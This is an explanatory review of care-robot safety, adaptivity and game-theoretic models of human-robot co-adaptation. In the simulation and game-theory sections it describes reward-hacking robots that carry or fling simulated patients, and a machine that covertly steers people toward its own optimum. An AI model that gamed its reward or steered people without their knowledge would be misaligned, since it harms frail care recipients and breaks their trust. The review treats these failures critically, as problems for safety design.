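# Safe assistive robots in healthcare: adaptive human-robot interaction and the risks of centralised co-optimisation

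## What care robots do and what it means to optimise them centrally

An assistive robot helps a person with daily activities or care. It may feed, wash or lift them, fetch things, or remind them to drink. The care recipient is usually ill, disabled or frail, and often has a human carer as well, such as a nurse, a paid aide or a spouse. The robot must not hurt someone who may be unable to move out of its way, and it must also adapt to that person, since two people with the same diagnosis may want quite different handling. Roboticists disagree about how to achieve both. Some train the robot together with a computer model of the person and give the pair one shared objective, an approach that critics call centralised. Others give the robot and the person separate objectives and have the robot infer what the person wants.

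### The robots, and which of them touch people

The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. For most of what follows, a robot's type matters less than whether it has to touch anyone to do its job.

Research robots for feeding, bathing and dressing people are often general-purpose robotic arms that stand beside a bed or are fixed to a wheelchair and grip a spoon, a washcloth or the sleeve of a hospital gown. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) lists feeding and drinking robots, body-weight supports, robotic arms and exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) among the products already on sale. It also describes assistive machines that stay under their user's control throughout.

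Lifting robots have the most physical contact with people, because they carry a person's whole weight. Japanese humanoids made the first bed-to-chair transfers of people between 2006 and 2015, following a path fixed in advance while a caregiver did parts of the work, such as lifting the legs. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the current state of the art, in which the humanoid AIREC moved a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. AIREC replayed movements from a simulation without reacting to what happened, and the same replay sometimes failed. Each shoulder motor would have to supply about 375 newton-metres to hold a 50 kg person, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Less ambitious machines share the load with the person. CHIRON, a ceiling-mounted prototype described in the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*,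 helps frail older adults move about, and its developers have studied how people get from sitting to standing.

Fetching robots and social robots don't need to touch anyone. Chen's *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (2026) describes a care home in Wuzhen, China, where a service robot brings a resident a meal while others do gymnastics by copying a small robot called Xiaobai. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) follows Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that rolls out several times a day to prompt a man with dementia to eat lunch, drink water or exercise. But a robot designed not to touch people can still come into contact with them. The ABC News report notes that a humanoid that trips endangers anyone too slow to get clear. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one therapist, when asked about robots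 that escort residents along a corridor, wanted one that residents could lean on, which would make it a physical support.

### What safety requires

A feeding robot has to touch people, so its designers must limit the force and speed of contact rather than fence the robot off, as a factory can. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to pain and injury experiments on volunteers and cadavers, which also shaped the contact limits in standards. Many of the cadavers came from older adults, and injury estimates from such bodies have very wide error margins, which is a problem for a field whose users are largely old. A sudden robot movement can also startle a person into an involuntary jerk, which may injure them if they are near a spoon or a razor.

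Someone must also be able to stop the robot. MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype, holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a mammogram, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes how it stops. If the patient or the radiographer says "stop", the arms halt, but the system keeps sensing and can recover under supervision. A separate hardware button disables the motors. When a session ends, the arms go soft and stay in place for the few seconds until staff take the patient's weight.

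Stopping a robot is not always safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the three categories of stop that engineers use. Category 0 removes power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. If the robot is halfway through lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair, removing power may drop them, while halting with the power on leaves them hanging in mid-air, perhaps in pain, until someone comes. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous machines, therefore has the robot reach a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position, before it gives up any further authority. But the same protocol keeps an immediate category 0 stop for the most serious breaches, whatever the robot is doing, and during a lift that is the action most likely to drop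 the patient. *Physical AI* seems right that the fallback has to come from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the particular machine can cause harm.

Humanoids make this harder because they can fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a factory humanoid as standing still in balance, and explicitly rules out a collapse with the power off. AIREC has a monitor that halts it when its balance point leaves the area under its base. Halting is enough when the robot is carrying a mannequin, but a person would still be in danger after it stopped.

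Dignity is a matter of safety as well as comfort, though engineers tend to treat it only as comfort. MammoBot tracks the patient with thermal sensors so that no camera records her undressed. The radiographer asks for the patient's consent before each large change of position, and the patient can stop the session at any point. Hamad and colleagues list comfort, familiarity, predictability, a sense of control, transparency and trust as the main influences on whether people feel safe with a robot. These factors also directly affect the risk of physical harm. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of MammoBot's hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the system's state, while every component was working as designed. A patient who knows what the arm will do next is less likely to move at the wrong moment.

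### What adaptivity requires

Care robots have to work with people whose bodies differ. Miller and colleagues trained lifting policies in simulation across heights from 115 to 180 cm and weights from 11 to 33 kg. Impairments also differ, so one person's arm may shake, another's may be weak, and a third's elbow may not straighten. *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, a call for research papers, highlights progressive conditions, in which a user's physical and cognitive abilities keep changing and the safety of the whole system changes with them. Fatigue and mood also cause smaller changes within a day, so an escort robot may need to move more slowly at supper than at breakfast to match the same resident's pace.

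A care robot has to adapt to people's preferences as well as their abilities. In *Assistax*, a set of simulated care tasks, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) give each simulated person preferences about how much force the robot uses, how fast it moves and how often it makes fresh contact. A long, steady scratch therefore scores better than a series of pokes. The researchers also imagine a robot in a care home, which would have to suit every resident and cope with a changing roster of nurses, doctors and visiting relatives.

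The conflict with safety arises, for example, when a robot arm feeds a woman whose head shakes. A standard simulation of this tremor, from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), shifts the target angle of the head by up to 20 degrees, first one way and then the other, ten times a second. Real tremor is less regular. A cautious arm moves slowly, touches lightly and backs off at any unexpected contact, but her tremor makes such contact routine, so the arm keeps retreating and fails to feed her.

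An adaptive arm would learn the rhythm of her tremor, time its approach to match, and stop treating every knock of her lip against the spoon as an alarm, so that she can eat. But she may also knock the spoon because she is pushing it away, having had enough or finding the food too hot. An arm that has learned to ignore small knocks may also ignore her refusal. Adaptation also creates a difficulty for whoever has to vouch for the arm, because the arm they tested on Monday is designed to adapt and behaves differently by Friday.

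### Policy, reward and simulation

Software of this kind has a *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. In Erickson and colleagues' feeding task, the policy is a small neural network. Ten times a second, it takes in the position of the spoon, the angles of the arm's joints, the force at the gripper and the pose of the person's head, and outputs a small change to each joint angle. Programmers write a *reward* rather than the policy itself. The reward scores each moment, adding points for moving the spoon closer to the mouth and getting food into it, and deducting points for spills and rough contact. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the network over many attempts so that actions that led to higher total scores become more likely.

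The robot learns from 50,000 attempts at spoon-feeding, each twenty seconds long. That adds up to about eleven and a half days of uninterrupted feeding, most of it done badly. No one could ask a disabled volunteer to sit through that, so the robot learns in *simulation*, a physics program that models both the robot and a person, where mistakes hurt nobody.

The method finds whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the programmer intended. Miller and colleagues trained a comparison version of their lifting robot that was rewarded only for moving the person closer to the wheelchair. One run produced a robot that carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, and two other runs produced robots that flung the person through the air. The robot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on what the reward includes, and the argument over centralised optimisation starts there.

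### One reward or two

The notation of Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, is the clearest. A task reward, r_task, scores getting the job done: the food reaches the mouth. A preference reward, r_pref, scores how the robot does it (gently, say, or without spills) and varies from person to person. The person cares about both:

r_H = r_task + r_pref

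A robot that cannot see anyone's preferences has only the task:

r_R = r_task

The missing term can matter a lot. One of Qin and colleagues' simulated diners weights excessive force at 5 and spilled food at 1, while another weights force at 0.005 and spills at 10. Relative to spills, force matters ten thousand times more to the first diner. Training on r_task alone doesn't reward a robot for treating them differently. In Hinckeldey and colleagues' tasks, preferences account for 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum possible score at any moment.

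*Co-optimisation* closes the gap by training the robot's policy and the simulated person's policy together to raise a single shared score, which includes the person's preferences. The policies remain separate networks, and the robot's network has no direct access to the simulated person's observations while it works. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Clegg, Erickson and colleagues, 2019), for instance, the simulated person's network receives a measure of the person's impairment, which the robot's network has to infer from touch and posture.

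In *distributed optimisation* each party pursues its own objective. The person acts on r_H. The robot starts from r_task and adds an estimate of r_pref, which it forms by watching the person or by asking. Qin and colleagues' robot only watches. Its programmers supply the whole list of things a diner might mind, and the robot estimates only how much each one matters. The list does not include being fed in front of visitors, which a diner might hate.

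In 2019, Clegg and colleagues introduced co-optimisation for dressing, and Erickson and colleagues extended it to scratching, bathing, feeding and drinking. Erickson and colleagues reported that robots did better with an active simulated partner than with a motionless one. In 2024, Qin and colleagues objected that such work assumes a "centralized system". They argued that real robots have no direct access to what people want, and that people find it hard to put their wishes into words.

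This objection needs qualifying as a complaint about training. Clegg and colleagues had already pointed out that the reward is needed only during training, so it can draw on information that no robot in a bedroom would have. Once training ends, the robot runs on its policy and needs no access to anyone's preferences. Qin and colleagues also train their robot and their simulated person side by side, but their robot learns from a different score. The objection has most force after training, when the robot meets a real person. Co-optimisation gives the robot habits suited to the preferences in its training reward and to a partner who was learning to accommodate it. The woman with the tremor has not learned to do that. The objection applies more strongly to some later work than to the 2019 papers. When Hinckeldey and colleagues switch preferences on, both the robot and the simulated person receive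 them as inputs, and in a real home somebody would have to supply those numbers.

### Three places to centralise

"Centralised" can refer to three different arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

In *training*, central optimisation means that the robot and the simulated person share one reward. This is called co-optimisation, and most of the experiments concern it.

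At the level of *control*, central optimisation means that one planner chooses actions for everybody while care is under way. Clegg and colleagues cite an earlier program by Ariel Kapusta and others that comes close. It searched in simulation for a dressing plan suited to one individual's impairments, with alternating steps for the person and the robot. A fuller version would also direct the carer. In the feeding example, it might prompt the carer to steady the woman's chin, prompt her to open her mouth, and then move the spoon forward. The weakness is that the planner can command only the robot, and its instructions to the two humans are requests. This woman cannot hold her head still when asked, and she is entitled to refuse the other requests.

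At the level of the *fleet*, central optimisation means one model that a manufacturer trains and updates for robots in many homes. Hinckeldey and colleagues do not run a fleet, but they have a similar aim, a single robot policy that can help any new user without being trained for that individual. They train the policy to maximise its average score over a varied population of simulated people, each counting equally. If this woman's tremor is unusual, the policy can serve her badly and lose very little of its score. A near-choking in one home could lead to a correction in every other home, but a mistaken correction would spread just as widely, perhaps overnight, to arms that had been feeding people safely.

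A system can be centralised at one of these levels but not others. Qin and colleagues' robot works out each diner's preferences on its own, but it could still receive its software from a central server that supplies ten thousand other robots.

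## Game theory of a person and a robot that both adapt

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. For example, the best place for a feeding arm to stop the spoon depends on how far the woman it feeds leans, and how far she leans depends on where the spoon usually stops. If only the arm adapted, she would be a fixed part of its surroundings and ordinary optimisation would be enough. When both adapt, the best choice for each changes as the other's behaviour changes. Game theory identifies the pairs of behaviours at which they could settle, some of which are much better for her than others.

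### The two-agent model

Supporters and critics of co-optimisation mostly start from the same mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Qin and colleagues write it with five elements, which in the feeding example are as follows.

- S is the set of possible states. A state covers everything that matters at one instant, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of her head, the food on the spoon, and things nobody can see from outside, such as whether she is full.
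- A is the set of joint actions. At each step she chooses a_H and the robot chooses a_R, and the two together make up one joint action.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ from state s after joint action a. Only the current state counts, however the pair got there, which is what "Markov" means.
- O is the set of observations. The robot has its force sensor and its view of her head, and she has her own hunger and her own view of the spoon. Neither has the whole state.
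- r(s, a) is the reward, a single number for each step.

Each party also has a policy, π_H for her and π_R for the robot, which can use only that party's own observations. One attempt in Erickson and colleagues' feeding task has 200 steps. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s₂₀₀, a₂₀₀) ]

The word "decentralised" is misleading here. It describes who sees and acts while the spoon is moving, not who chose the policies. A single optimiser can choose both policies months beforehand, as happens in co-optimisation.

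Using a single r assumes that the modeller knows what this particular woman cares about and can put it on the same scale as getting food into her mouth. Maximising J over both policies also treats her policy, π_H, as something the optimiser can choose. The optimiser returns a matched pair of policies, but an engineer can install only the robot's, π_R.

Qin and colleagues replace the single reward with separate rewards, r_H for the person and r_R for the robot, which strictly makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. The pair of policies that is best for the person may then not be best for the robot, whereas under a shared reward the same pair is best for both. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) keeps one reward but moves part of it, such as the place where a person itches, into the hidden part of the state.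 The robot then tries to maximise the same reward as the person without knowing exactly what that reward is.

### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave that arrangement its best-known form. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants by watching what they do. The usual version treats the person as if she were alone and acting efficiently, which rules out teaching. For example, someone who quickly makes herself a coffee shows a watching robot little about where the spare filters are.

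Their game adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters. At the start, one of them, θ, is drawn at random from a distribution that both parties know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). For a feeding robot, θ might be the weights a diner puts on force and on spills. The robot's belief is a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as the person acts. Later writers call such games assistance games.

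Because the person and the robot share the same payoff, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn, although nobody has programmed either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples and infers only that she prefers them will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

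In care, a diner might turn her head away from a spoon that was only slightly too hot, because one clear refusal now saves her many hot spoonfuls later. A robot that assumed she was reacting only to this spoonful would misread her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared instructive demonstrations with efficient ones in a grid navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, and the robot learned more from the instructive ones. The demonstrators were programs, so the result shows what a good teacher could achieve, not how many people teach that way. Someone with dementia may not be able to.

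These games are hard to solve, since algorithms for general Dec-POMDPs can take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule specifying her action for each θ she might have. The coordinator needs to track only the physical state and the robot's belief. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of θ values. Five actions and ten values of θ give 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person already has all the information. Their method also works for people who do not act perfectly rationally.

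Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the agent that does not know the shared reward must commit to a policy at the start of each round, and learns from how its partner responds. This is closer to a care robot whose behaviour changes with each software release than to one that adjusts after every spoonful.

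Assistance games are less of an alternative to centralisation than they look, because the reward is common, as in co-optimisation, and the reduction uses a coordinator to compute both policies in one place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both parties is infeasible in reality, and they left the problem of how two independent parties arrive at matching policies to later work. Their game adds uncertainty about the goal, which gives the robot a reason to pay attention to what the person does.

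A robot that pays attention to a person's moves can still build the wrong thing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, someone who wants the first shape must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants the second can equally well put it at the side or on top. If the robot starts with less than a one-third probability on the first shape, it will finish the second whichever move the person makes.

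The same arithmetic applies to a spoon. Suppose the arm starts with a probability of 1/4 that a diner has had enough. A diner who has had enough always pushes the spoon away, and a hungry diner with a tremor knocks it half the time. After one push, Bayes' rule gives

P(had enough | push) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 0.4

and the arm offers another spoonful. A second push raises the figure to 4/7, so she gets one unwanted spoonful and then the arm stops. In the block game there is no second chance, because the robot's next block completes the wrong shape.

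To solve this, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot assume that the person chose her action partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where it could not be mistaken, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. They prove that, for one class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in a single step, and that the person can then always correct the robot. Critics had pointed out that the approach depends on people choosing their actions to be informative. Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot built this way responds more to what the person does, whether or not she meant to teach it. This answer works well for building blocks but less well for a woman whose tremor produces pushes she did not choose, since a more responsive arm would also respond more to those. A separate signal, such as the spoken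 "stop" that halts MammoBot, would serve her better.

### Arbitrary conventions

Joint training has another problem, even when everyone knows the reward and agrees with it. Suppose a feeding arm can work in two ways. It can stop short of a patient's lips and wait for her to lean in, or it can move all the way in while she holds still. Either way works if her action matches the arm's. If the arm stops and she holds still, they both wait, and if the arm moves in while she leans forward, they collide. The arm can also move slowly enough to work whether she leans in or holds still, but then the meal takes a long time.

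| | She leans in | She holds still |
|---|---|---|
| Arm stops and waits | 1 | 0 |
| Arm moves in | 0 | 1 |
| Arm creeps in slowly | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An optimiser that controls both parties will find one of the two outcomes worth 1. Both score the same, so the networks' random starting values may determine which one it finds. Once the pair has settled on a convention, neither side gains by changing alone, so further training gives them no incentive to leave it. Training treats the slow approach, which scores 0.8, as a mistake and removes it.

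The arm then assists real people, half of whom lean in and half of whom hold still. Its convention scores 1 with half of them and 0 with the rest, an average of 0.5, while the slow approach would have scored 0.8 with everyone. The convention scores better than the slow approach only if more than 80 per cent of people share it. Training scores cannot reveal the problem, because the simulated partner always follows the convention.

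An arm that adapts can do better than either. If it tries one convention and switches for good after a failure, it loses half a point on average over the whole meal, which beats the slow approach from the third spoonful onwards. It should try stopping and waiting first, because a mismatch then causes a pause, whereas moving in first risks a collision. But this assumes that she keeps to her habit while the arm changes. If both switch after every failure, they stay mismatched, like two people dodging the same way in a corridor.

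In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues tested agents with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did well with those copies but much worse with people. They addressed this by training agents with a model of human play made from recordings. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues instead trained agents with a varied population of simulated partners, using no human data. *AssistanceZero* builds on both lines of work.

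He and colleagues describe policies trained for collaboration as more brittle than those trained for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a reason to expect this. It guarantees that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game earns at least a certain amount against any opponent. A strategy from a shared-reward game has no such guarantee, so it may work very well with the partner it was made for but be useless with another.

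Real people may also switch between "leans in" and "holds still". They often start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and then adapt to it only partly. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models a person whose reward changes at random over time as her expectations develop. The robot then also has to choose between getting on with the task and showing her what it can do.

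### A game small enough to solve by hand

In the spoon example both parties want the same thing. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which they do not. The person chooses a number h and the machine chooses a number m. Each has a cost to keep low:

c_H(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

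c_M(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1, m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0, m = 0, so no outcome is ideal for both. A care robot's goal could conflict with a resident's in a similar way if, for instance, a care home scored the robot on how quickly residents finished their meals.

Suppose first that each side treats the other's number as given. Setting the derivative of c_H with respect to h to zero gives the person's best reply, h = m/3 − 2/15. Doing the same for c_M with respect to m gives the machine's best reply, m = h. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. The person's cost there is 0.144.

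Now suppose that the machine always replies at once with m = h, and that the person takes this into account. Her cost becomes

c_H(h, h) = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

which is lowest at h = 0.2. The machine follows, so m is also 0.2. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads and the other responds, and here the person leads. Her cost drops to 0.080, and the machine's stays at 0.020. Nothing about either side's wishes has changed. She does better purely because she can count on the machine's response.

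A central optimiser with equal concern for both sides would minimise c_H + c_M. Setting both derivatives of the sum to zero gives

3h − (4/3)m + 2/15 = 0 and (22/15)m − (4/3)h − 22/75 = 0

and therefore h ≈ 0.075 and m ≈ 0.268. The person's cost is now only 0.040.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
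| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Lowest sum of costs | 0.075 | 0.268 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Machine keeps to that plan, person replies with her best h | −0.044 | 0.268 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

The joint plan leaves the machine slightly worse off than at either the Nash or the Stackelberg equilibrium. Giving the machine's cost a weight of 1.1 corrects this by moving the plan to about (0.071, 0.253), where the cost is 0.043 for the person and 0.019 for the machine. Both are then better off than at either equilibrium, which is an argument for centralisation.

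The last row of the table shows the problem with the plan. If the machine holds m at 0.268, the person can lower her cost by a further 0.007 by moving to h = −0.044, which more than doubles the machine's cost. She need not be selfish or even aware of the plan to end up there; she only has to keep adjusting until she is comfortable. If the machine then adjusts to her, and she to it, each treating the other's last move as fixed, they move step by step to the Nash point, where her cost is 0.144, more than three times the 0.040 she would have had under the plan.

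### What people did in the game

Chasnov and colleagues tested the game online in three experiments, each with 20 participants. Participants moved a cursor left and right to keep a bar on the screen, whose height reflected c_H, as short as possible. They could not see what the machine was doing, and the software randomly swapped left and right so that nobody could memorise the answer.

In the first experiment the machine reduced its own cost in small steps, and the researchers varied the size of the steps. At the slowest setting the machine stayed at −0.2, and people's choices clustered around the Nash point. At the fastest it copied the person's number immediately, and people's choices clustered around the Stackelberg point, which is better for them. This happened because the bar showed people the combined result of their own move and the machine's response, and a fast machine responded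 quickly enough for them to learn from it. So a robot that adapts quickly can give control to the person.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people's actions depended on its own, then used that estimate to choose the best rule for itself. People adjusted to the new rule, and the cycle ran for ten rounds. The change favoured the people and disadvantaged the machine. The theory predicts an end point of roughly (0.276, 0.373), where the person's cost is about 0.060 and the machine's has risen from 0.020 to about 0.043. The rules moved significantly towards that prediction, but the shift in actions was not statistically significant.

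The third experiment should worry anyone designing a care robot. The machine used a rule of the form m = Lh and varied the slope L. After each pair of 20-second trials with slightly different slopes, it moved L in whichever direction had lowered its own cost. It neither had nor tried to build a model of the person's cost. People's choices moved to the machine's optimum at (0, 0), and by the end the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible.

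If m = Lh, the part of the person's cost that pulls her away from zero is (2/15 − 22L/75)h. When L = 1, this term pulls her to 0.2. When L = 5/11, it vanishes and her best choice is 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. She is doing the best she can at every moment, but the machine's choice of L determines what is best for her. For example, a feeding arm scored on short mealtimes might learn to bring the next spoonful sooner whenever she paused to talk, because this made her pause less. She would be responding sensibly each time, but would end up eating faster than she liked.

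When the machine steered people, their predicted cost was 0.096, which is a fifth higher than with the fast follower but a third lower than at the Nash point with a machine that does not move. The objection to steering is that the machine chose the outcome and people could not tell that it had.

Chasnov and colleagues published the study in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. A partly overlapping team had already run a follow-up, reported in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They used versions of the game in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one, with 30 participants per version. Fast adaptation favoured the person again. The team also tried displaying a small map of the person's costs around the cursor, which shifted people back towards the Nash point. This is probably because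 the map showed what each nearby position would cost if the machine stayed where it was, so people who followed it were treating the machine as fixed and giving up the advantage of leading.

These experiments show that the theory predicts people's behaviour well when someone else has set their goal. Participants in the original study each spent 10 to 14 minutes moving a cursor, and none took part as patients. Nothing touched them, and a bar on the screen grew taller when they chose badly. A person being fed has no such bar, may want several things at once, and may be too tired to keep searching for her best response. These limits probably weaken the steering result least, since it shows that a simple algorithm can steer alert adults who are trying their best, and nothing suggests that frail people would be harder to steer.

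### From a cursor to a wrist

Physical contact changes the game because both parties push on the same object and each can feel the other pushing. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* proposed treating such tasks as differential games, in which equations of motion continuously link the players' moves. In 2019 Li and colleagues used this idea to build a controller that estimated how its user was controlling the movement and chose the robot's best response. According to Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, it did better than a controller that acted independently of the user. But it learned about the user from errors, so when the two performed well together and made none, it could not identify what the user was trying to do.

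Hafs and colleagues built a successor that plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, and tested it on a robotic exoskeleton for the wrist. Participants bent the wrist up and down to follow a moving target while the device carried a 1 kg load. The controller assumes that the person minimises a mixture of tracking error and her own effort, and about a hundred times a second it re-estimates how much weight she puts on accuracy. It then computes a Nash equilibrium between her supposed cost and its own. Its own cost includes a term

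(1 − λ)u_r² + λu_h²

where u_r is the robot's torque and u_h is hers. At λ = 0 the robot mostly saves its own effort, and at λ = 1 it mostly saves hers.

In the first test, ten people alternated between a minute of trying and a minute of relaxing. The estimated weight on accuracy rose when they tried and dropped rapidly when they relaxed, so the device could distinguish the two. Another twenty people then used it repeatedly. They worked less hard and tracked the target better than without assistance. About 74 per cent of the variation in the estimated weight lay between people rather than between one person's trials, so the estimate reflected something stable about each person.

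Raising λ made people do less but hardly changed their accuracy. At λ = 1, the differences between individuals no longer matched those at other settings, and people became more passive as the robot took over. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much of the work the user does. Doing less may suit someone who wants her arm moved but be counterproductive for someone trying to regain its use.

The experiments support the claim that a controller which models people as controlling their movements in a game-theoretic manner helps them and gets sensible responses. Hafs and colleagues go further and regard the results as compelling evidence that people do control their movements this way. The controller's predictions of people's torque were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, on a device whose own torque the researchers had capped at 2. All 30 participants were young adults without known impairments,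 moving one joint along a path that the robot knew in advance. A patient whose muscles tighten involuntarily after a stroke would put force on the device that is unrelated to what she is trying to do, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this.

### When one objective helps

Central control can also help people achieve things that they miss as separate players. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) built a movement task based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each look after themselves both do worse than if they had cooperated. Pairs of people mostly ended at the Nash solution, but when one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution.

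The two hands had one brain that knew both costs and could carry out both halves of the plan. Lazarski and Fisac make the same point about assistance games, which collapse into a single decision problem for a "hive mind" once the robot knows the person's goal and the two act as one. Both conditions are easy to meet when every player is a machine. MammoBot's two arms, for example, should share a plan for supporting a patient, and nothing in this literature is a reason against it. The conditions can also hold between a robot and a person if the person knows the plan and is willing and able to follow it. An arm that says "I'll stop here, please lean in" solves the convention problem for anyone who can hear, understand and lean. The message doesn't help someone with advanced dementia, and a diner who could follow the plan may still prefer not to.

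Separate objectives require less of the person, since the robot does not depend on her following a role designed for her. But they don't automatically protect her. In Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, the machine had its own objective, learned only from people's behaviour, and steered them to the result that suited that objective. A helpful machine differs from that one in its objective. Qin and colleagues' robot adds its estimate of the person's preferences to its own reward, while in an assistance game the robot's reward is the person's from the start. Both approaches depend on her behaviour carrying enough information about what she wants, which is least certain for people with tremor, weakness or confusion. If the robot's estimate is wrong, it will use the same methods to steer her towards the wrong result, even though it is designed to help her.

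The robot may not need to keep adapting. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto et al., 2015) studies devices in which a decoder translates brain activity into movements, such as those of a cursor. The user learns to use the decoder while the decoder learns from the user. The paper proves that, under the assumptions of its framework, this mutual learning cannot do better than the best fixed decoder with a user who learns it as well as possible. If this result also held for care robots, certifying them could be easier, because a robot that stays the same is much easier to test. But someone would have to find the best fixed design for each user at the outset, and the user would have to be able to learn it. Even then, a user with a progressive illness may need a different design within months.

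## Simulations that train the robot together with a simulated person

An assistive robot needs someone to practise on, and since 2019 that has often been a simulated person who learns at the same time as the robot. Robots trained this way succeed in more than 80 per cent of attempts at some tasks, but mostly with the partner they trained with. How well they would work with a new person depends on how the programmers built the simulated partner, what they rewarded, and whom they tested the robot on.

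### How co-optimisation works

In Clegg and colleagues' simplest task, a robot arm pulls one sleeve of a hospital gown up a person's right arm. Training runs in a loop.

1. The simulator starts the robot's grip on the sleeve at a random point in front of the person, and gives her a random degree of impairment.
2. A hundred times a second, the person's network takes in her joint angles, what she can feel, the state of the garment and a measure of her impairment. The robot's network takes in its own joint angles, the force at its gripper, the positions of her joints, and readings from six sensors that detect her body through cloth from up to 15 cm away.
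3. Each network outputs a small change to its own body's pose, and a physics engine works out what happens to both bodies and the cloth.
4. The simulator gives both networks the same reward.
5. After 40,000 of these decisions, or about 67 attempts of six seconds each, the learning algorithm adjusts both networks. The loop then repeats, 700 to 1,500 times in all.

Training updates both networks at once, here and in Erickson and colleagues' Assistive Gym, though some later work alternates between them. If the simulated person happens to lift her elbow early and the sleeve slides on, the score rises and both networks become more likely to repeat what they just did. The simulated person learns to help this particular robot, which learns to rely on her help.

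Both teams model three kinds of impairment, drawing the severity at random.

| Impairment | Clegg and colleagues | Erickson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary movement | Random noise of up to 15% of each affected joint's range | Head or arm swings by up to 20 degrees |
| Weakness | 10 to 60% of normal strength | 25 to 100% of normal strength |
| Limited movement | Elbow range anywhere from normal to a single fixed pose | Joint limits at 50 to 100% of normal |

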